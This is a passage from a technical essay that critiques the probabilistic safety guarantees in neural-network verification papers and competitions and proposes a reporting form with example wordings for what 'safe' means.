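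Marzari and colleagues' journal version of December 2025 adds an illustration and a remark that the ball is cut off near the boundary, but it keeps the formula for a full ball. For a box with sides of length s, replacing Δ/L with Δ/(2sL) corrects both errors when Δ is small. The printed formula is therefore safe when the sides are at most 0.5, as they are in the paper's image tests. It is of little use in those tests, though, because a small ball in hundreds of dimensions has almost no volume. Marzari and colleagues also warn that the bound may become too loose in high dimensions.

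### Extreme value theory and the claim about any input

Their main result, Theorem 3.7, uses extreme value theory, which studies how the smallest and largest values in a sample behave as the sample grows. If the two smallest values are far apart, the true minimum may be well below both. The method therefore lowers the sampled minimum by

(Y₂ − Y₁) / ((1−p)^(−a) − 1),

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the two smallest values, p is the permitted failure probability, and a describes how quickly values become rare near the minimum. It estimates a from the sample and treats the maximum in the same way. The theorem then states that the neuron's value lies in the widened range with probability at least 1−2p for any input in the box.

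This claim rests on an asymptotic result, and the theorem doesn't bound the error for a finite sample. The estimate of a is also approximate. So the probability 1−2p isn't guaranteed for 10,000 samples or for 350,000.

As with the flawed toy cart, the samples may miss a narrow spike. If they do, Y₁, Y₂, the estimate of a, and the widened range are the same as they would be without the spike.

When the input has many dimensions, even a smooth neuron can be far from the limit. Suppose a neuron in the first layer sums the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit image with weights of equal size. If every pixel varies independently and uniformly within its permitted range, the neuron's true minimum is about 48 standard deviations below its average. The smallest of 350,000 sampled values is typically less than five standard deviations below. The formula then has to extrapolate the remaining nine tenths of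 the distance, using the spacing of a few extreme values. Interval arithmetic gives this neuron's exact range with almost no computation.

The printed exponent also seems to be wrong. Suppose that, close to the true minimum l*, the probability of a value within x of l* is proportional to x^a. In a large sample, the quantity

((Y₁ − l*) / (Y₂ − l*))^a

is then almost uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so it is at most 1−p with probability 1−p. Solving for l* gives the paper's expression with the exponent −1/a in place of −a. The two agree only for a = 1. At the corner of a two-dimensional box, a is typically 2. For p = 0.01, the printed margin is then a quarter of the derived one, and the confidence for one end of the range is 96% instead of 99%. For a = 10, it would be 37%.

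The toy example allows a direct check, since its true ranges are easy to work out.

| Quantity | True range | Sampled range | Range after widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ + x₂ | [−5, 7] | [−4.96, 6.97] | [−5.02, 6.99] |
| −3x₁ + 4x₂ | [−10, 18] | [−9.91, 17.98] | [−10.00, 18.10] |
| 4a₁ − 2a₂ | [−36, 22] | [−35.96, 21.90] | [−36.21, 22.28] |
| 2a₁ + a₂ | [0, 20] | [0, 19.91] | [0, 19.92] |
| Output | [−33, 18.86] | [−32.82, 18.80] | [−34.02, 18.83] |

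Three of the five widened ranges still miss the true maximum. Marzari and colleagues point this out for the output and give it as a reason to combine sampling with linear bounds, which add slack. With the widened ranges, the linear lower bound is −34.91. It holds for every input because of this slack, even though some of the ranges that the theorem needs are wrong.

### Ninety-nine percent for one neuron or for all

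Even if Theorem 3.7 held exactly, the confidence for a whole network would depend on the number of neurons. Marzari and colleagues correctly use a union bound to get an overall confidence of 1−2mp for m neurons. But in their tightness tests they set p = 0.01 and describe the final results as at least 99% certain. With 1,024 neurons, 1−2mp is about −19, so the union bound gives no guarantee.

An overall confidence of 99% for 1,024 neurons requires p to be about 0.000005. The margin is roughly inversely proportional to p when p is small. For one of the paper's digit classifiers, the average margin was 8.8% of the smallest sampled value at p = 0.01, and it would be about 2,000 times as large at p = 0.000005. The journal version reports the same trade-off over a narrower range. Once the confidence per neuron rises above 99.5%, the sampled ranges give looser bounds than α-CROWN, a sound refinement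 of CROWN.

These figures are difficult to reconcile with the paper's main comparison. In that comparison, the same classifier tolerates image changes 1.6 times as large as CROWN can certify, at a stated overall confidence of 99%. The largest improvement, a factor of 3.62, is for a bigger network. Margins calculated for 99% overall confidence should have been far too wide to produce these improvements.

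The complete verifier needs a further correction. When it cannot decide about a box, it splits the box and samples new ranges for each part, but it still reports a confidence of 1−2mp. If it relies on ranges from 100 parts, p must be 100 times smaller for the union bound to give that confidence.

As with the image-based controllers, the experimental results look better than the theory. An exact solver could compute the true output ranges for one digit classifier. The bounds from sampled ranges contained the true range for all ten outputs and were tighter than α-CROWN's. For the first output, the true range was 1.77 wide, compared with 2.06 for the sampled method and 2.57 for α-CROWN. This test used a single image and p = 0.01.

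The method is appealing in practice because it gives verdicts in cases that sound verifiers cannot settle. Marzari and colleagues report in their preprint that, on two image benchmarks, α,β-CROWN left eight instances undecided, and the version with sampled ranges declared all eight safe in about a quarter to a third of the total time. There are no exact answers to check these verdicts against, so only the probabilistic argument supports them. They describe the loss of confidence as 0.01%, but going from 100% to 99% is a loss of one percentage point.

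Marzari and colleagues present their method as a complement to formal verification for difficult cases. On the evidence in the paper, the ranges are good guesses. They support a two-layer claim if engineers use the corrected sample sizes or test the final bound on fresh inputs. The claim about every input holds only asymptotically and requires the corrected exponent.

### "Formal safety assurances" with exceptions

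The third paper has a different problem, in its wording rather than its theorem. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (Lin and Bansal, 2022) starts from DeepReach, a tool that trains a neural network to approximate a value function. The true value of a state is positive if some controller can keep the system out of the unsafe set until the horizon ends. The learned function also defines a controller, which steers towards states of higher value. But training errors can give an unsafe state a positive learned value.

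Their remedy is to raise the threshold. Let δ be the highest learned value of any state from which the learned controller fails. Every state with a learned value above δ is then safe, as their Lemma 1 states. This would be a worst-case claim, but it needs the exact δ, which is usually too hard to compute. They therefore estimate it by sampling:

1. Draw N random states whose learned value is above the current threshold.
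2. Simulate the learned controller from each of them.
3. If any run fails, raise the threshold to the highest learned value among the failed states and return to step 1.
4. If no run fails, stop and report all states above the threshold as safe.

The sampled threshold cannot exceed the exact threshold δ, because it is the highest value among only some of the failing states. The reported set therefore contains every state the exact threshold would certify, and possibly some unsafe ones.

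Theorem 1 accounts for this. If

N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + 1),

then with probability at least 1−β, at most a fraction ε of the reported set is unsafe. This is a two-layer claim.

The required N is large enough to allow for the repeated tests. A set with an unsafe fraction above ε passes a single round with probability at most (1−ε)^N, which is below β²/7. Even over 7/β rounds, the total probability of accepting such a set stays below β. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives 29,632 runs per round, about twice the number required for a single test under the zero-failure rule, and the stated confidence would still hold after seven million rounds. Lin and Bansal report that the procedure usually stops after three or four.

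The argument proves a slightly stronger result than the theorem. The theorem bounds the share of states from which no controller can stay safe. Because the test simulates the learned controller, the same bound applies to the share of states from which that controller fails, which is more useful to anyone who plans to run it.

The title refers to formal safety assurances, and the introduction sets the goal of "provable safety guarantees". Readers in control theory will normally take these phrases to mean that every state in the set is safe. The abstract is more precise and ends with "probabilistically safe reachable tubes". The list of contributions calls the correction with the exact δ "provably safe" and the version used in the experiments "probabilistically safe".

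The paper also emphasises that users can choose the confidence, 1 − β, as close to 1 as they like. This is true, but a smaller β doesn't remove the fraction ε of states that may be unsafe. Lin and Bansal say that the number of simulations required grows without limit as ε approaches zero. They also describe ε as a limit on the volume of unsafe states, but the theorem limits their share of the reported set.

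## How to write the guarantee of a hybrid pipeline

Lin and Bansal state their guarantee more carefully in their abstract than in their title. A competition result has even less room for detail than a title, because it is a single verdict. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly contest between tools that verify neural networks in isolation rather than in a closed loop. A correct "holds" or "violated" earns 10 points, an incorrect verdict loses 150, and "unknown" scores zero. The scoring does not distinguish proofs from statistical results.

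Some entrants still produce statistical results. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for their extremes with an optimiser, and reports "holds" if the range it found contains no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound", because the true range may be wider. SobolBox gave 204 such verdicts in the main track, where they could score as much as proofs. Two other tools, NNV and n2v, include a conformal mode, and the published totals don't show which of their verdicts came from it.

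Under this scoring, guessing "holds" raises the expected score if the guess is right more than 15 times out of 16. The odds are better in practice, because a false "holds" usually goes unnoticed unless another tool supplies a valid counterexample. One benchmark, SoundnessBench, includes hidden counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss, but SobolBox did not enter it.

Readers can also miss that a verdict applies to a changed problem. In the closed-loop competition, the results table by Sasaki and colleagues has a tick for CORA on the cart-pole, but the tick applies to a smaller initial set. The only sign of this in the table is an asterisk beside the benchmark's name.

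### A reporting form

The form below has a line for each fact that can change what "safe" means.

| Line | What the author writes |
|---|---|
| System | The loop or model that the claim is about, with its horizon |
| Initial states | The initial set, or the sampling distribution if the claim depends on one |
| Claim form | Worst-case, worst-case with confidence, two-layer, marginal or asymptotic |
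| Numbers | ε, β or α, and how much of each goes to each premise |
| Samples | What the engineers sampled, how many times and for what purpose |
| Choices after seeing the data | Every setting changed and every test repeated, or "none" |
| Sound implication | "If these premises are true, the system is safe in this sense" |
| Premises | Each premise, marked "proved", "assumed" or "estimated" |
| Rounding | Whether the tool controls its own rounding error, and whether the claim covers the arithmetic of the deployed controller |

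The wording of the guarantee depends largely on whether each premise is marked as proved, assumed or estimated. The author can leave out a proved premise, but states an assumed premise as an "if" condition and an estimated premise with its probability. An estimate without a valid probability bound, such as a Lipschitz constant taken from the steepest observed slope, counts as assumed.

The line on later choices is the easiest to fill in if engineers fix their settings in advance. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that participants chose their tools' parameters before the final test sets became public. Engineers who use conformal prediction can similarly write down the score, α and the number of runs before they calibrate. If they choose α after counting failures, they need a different proof,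 as Dietrich and colleagues point out.

Rounding needs two answers because a tool can bound the exact mathematical network correctly and still be wrong about the deployed one. In double precision, for example, adding 1 to 2⁵³ and then subtracting 2⁵³ can give 0, whereas subtracting first gives 1 (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025, *No Soundness in the Real World*). A deployed network may add its terms in a different order on different hardware, or from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues built networks that change their behaviour depending on the order or precision of the arithmetic, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them.

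Whether a verifier is sound against floating-point error can also depend on how engineers run it. According to its developers, PyRAT is sound against this error on a CPU, but it can also use a GPU to handle larger networks.

Counterexamples have the same problem. In 2025, the organisers of VNN-COMP found that some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another, so they published results both with and without a small numerical tolerance. In 2026, they checked every counterexample in a fixed software environment. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still earned full points, but its counterexample could not overturn another tool's "holds" result.

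### Three completed forms

The first example below is the toy cart with the intact two-neuron network. Interval propagation from the whole initial set proves only the first step safe. Suppose simulations lead the engineers to cut the initial set at zero. The half [0, 1] then gives [−0.5, 1], [−1, 1.25] and [−1.625, 1.75] after one, two and three steps, and the other half gives the mirror images. Every interval stays below 2, so the cart is safe for three steps.

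The other two examples use the braking cart, whose surrogate stops 0.10 metres short of the wall. In one, the engineers widen the surrogate's tube by the 58th smallest of 60 deviations. In the other, they have repaired the brakes and simulate the cart from 10,000 starting positions spaced 0.0001 metres apart, with the first and last half a space from the ends of the starting range. The deviation is 0.02 metres in every simulation. They assume a Lipschitz constant of 800, so the deviation between grid points could be up to 800 × 0.00005 = 0.04 metres larger. This gives a bound of 0.06 metres and leaves 0.04 metres for errors in the simulator.

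| Line | Simulation-guided partitioning | Inflated surrogate tube | Grid with an assumed Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Toy cart in exact arithmetic, three steps | Braking cart as simulated, until it stops | Repaired cart as described by the simulator's equations, until it stops |
| Initial states | Every position in [−1, 1] | Uniform on [0, 1] | Every position in [0, 1] |
| Claim form | Worst-case | Marginal | Worst-case, under two assumptions |
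| Numbers | None | α = 5%, all for one premise | No probabilities |
| Samples | A few runs, to place the cut | 60 runs, to bound the deviation | 10,000 runs on a grid |
| Choices after seeing the data | Position of the cut | None | None |
| Sound implication | If the computed sets for both halves stay short of 2, every position is safe | If the next deviation is within the bound and the widened tube misses the wall, the next run is safe | If both assumptions are true, every deviation is below 0.10 metres |
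| Premises | The halves cover the initial set: proved. The bounds are valid: proved | Surrogate's tube: proved. Next deviation within the bound: estimated. Independent runs from one distribution: assumed | Surrogate's tube: proved. Lipschitz constant at most 800: assumed. Simulator error below 0.04 metres: assumed |
| Rounding | Controlled, since double precision stores these bounds exactly; deployed arithmetic not covered | Controlled for the surrogate by rounding outwards; the runs include the simulator's rounding | Controlled for the surrogate; assumed small for the simulator |

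Each form leads to one sentence, shown here beside a faulty version.

| Pipeline | Guarantee | Faulty version | Wrong word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partitioning | From every position in [−1, 1], the modelled cart stays less than 2 from the middle for three steps. | With 99% confidence, the modelled cart stays less than 2 from the middle for three steps. | "confidence" |
| Surrogate tube | If 60 calibration runs and one new run start independently and uniformly in [0, 1], the probability that the pipeline reports "safe" and the new run hits the wall is at most 5%. | With probability 95%, every run stops before the wall. | "every" |
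| Grid | If the deviation has a Lipschitz constant of at most 800 and the simulator's error is below 0.04 metres, the cart stops before the wall from every position in [0, 1]. | The cart provably stops before the wall from every position in [0, 1]. | "provably" |

The faulty sentence about partitioning understates the guarantee. The pipeline passes the replacement test, so its verdict has no confidence level, and more simulations would not make it more certain.

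The surrogate tube's guarantee covers the next run, and the word "every" turns it into a claim about all runs. The unrepaired cart crashes from 0.1% of positions, but the pipeline reports "safe" unless at least three of the 60 calibration runs start in the crash band. It therefore reports "safe" for more than 99.99% of calibration draws, even though "every run stops" is false for this cart.

The "and" in the correct sentence matters too, because the crash rate after "safe" reports alone can be higher than 5%.

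Lindemann and colleagues describe a marginal bound as valid "with a confidence of 1 − δ", where δ is the permitted error rate. Authors should avoid the word "confidence" here, because readers may mistake it for the 1 − β of a two-layer claim.

In the grid example, the engineers have proved the whole "if" sentence but not its conclusion. A spike 0.00008 metres wide would fit between two grid points without changing any of the 10,000 results. If it reached 0.50 metres, the cart would crash from some positions. Only the assumed constant rules out such a spike, because its slope would be 12,000.

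### Guidance from competitions and standards bodies

Competitions already ask for some of this information. SV-COMP, a software verification competition, requires tool papers to describe the underlying theory, the algorithms, and the tool's strengths and weaknesses. These papers could also include the form. Competitions could add a verdict such as "statistically supported", which would give SobolBox an alternative to "holds" and "unknown". Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is stricter: to require a proof with every "holds", which a conformal result could not provide.

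The standards bodies ISO and IEC cover formal and statistical methods in separate documents, both about the robustness of networks rather than closed loops. The standard on formal methods (ISO/IEC, 2023) states that statistics can demonstrate robustness, but that "proving it requires some form of formal analysis". Under the standard's description, formal analysis starts from a model that captures all possible behaviours of the system and ends in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

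The ISO/IEC (2025) draft on statistical methods contains rules that match several lines of the form. Developers must justify their pass thresholds in the documentation. They may divide the test data into regions, but must justify the division so that it does not skew the evaluation. If the network's arithmetic changes at deployment, they should assess the effect statistically, including that of reordering operations. The vote by ISO/IEC members closed on 28 April 2026, and the text could still change.

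### "Formal", "verified", "provable" and "sound with high probability"

Lindemann and colleagues use "formal verification" in the title of their survey of conformal methods and list probabilistic guarantees as one type of formal safety guarantee. There is a good case for using "formal" this broadly. The conformal bound is a theorem with exact assumptions and a short proof, unlike a statement such as "the controller passed extensive tests". A claim about probability can also be formal. Katz and colleagues, for instance, used a sound calculation to bound the risk of a near collision. Conventional proofs have conditions too, as Szász and colleagues showed when they caused verifiers that are sound for the exact network to give wrong results.

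The argument for using "formally verified" narrowly is that readers take it to mean "no exceptions". Marzari and colleagues describe worst-case verification in almost those words, and call probabilistic and provable methods "fundamentally different in nature". Even Lindemann and colleagues explain in a sidebar that verification checks all possible behaviours, and present statistical techniques as an alternative that checks a fraction of them.

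Much of the disagreement over the word "formal" comes from what the proof is about. The conformal theorem bounds how often a procedure errs, whatever controller engineers apply it to, but it does not prove that a particular controller is safe. The margin of error in an opinion poll also rests on a theorem, but nobody would call the poll's result formally verified. "Formal" is therefore accurate in "a formal bound on the probability that the next run fails", but misleading in "a formally verified controller" if the evidence is a calibration sample.

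Another reason "verified" is ambiguous is that engineers also use "verification" for testing. In the ISO/IEC draft, the verification and validation stage consists of measuring a network's performance against thresholds. A certification engineer and a formal methods researcher could therefore read "verified controller" differently. Authors can prevent this by stating what they verified and how, for example "a sound tool verified the surrogate, and 60 runs support the bound on the real cart's deviation".

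A claim can be both provable and probabilistic, because "provable" describes how someone can establish the claim and "probabilistic" describes its content. Marzari and colleagues, however, use "provable" as the opposite of "probabilistic". "Provably" is safest directly beside the statement that has the proof, as in "the surrogate provably stops 0.10 metres short of the wall".

"Sound with high probability" is the hardest of these phrases to interpret. A pipeline that can return a false "safe" is not sound in the usual sense, but Marzari and colleagues describe sets as "probabilistically sound" and write about preserving soundness at a chosen confidence level.

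The phrase could mean a worst-case claim with confidence, a two-layer claim, or a marginal claim. Authors should write out the claim they mean and use "sound" only for the set computation.
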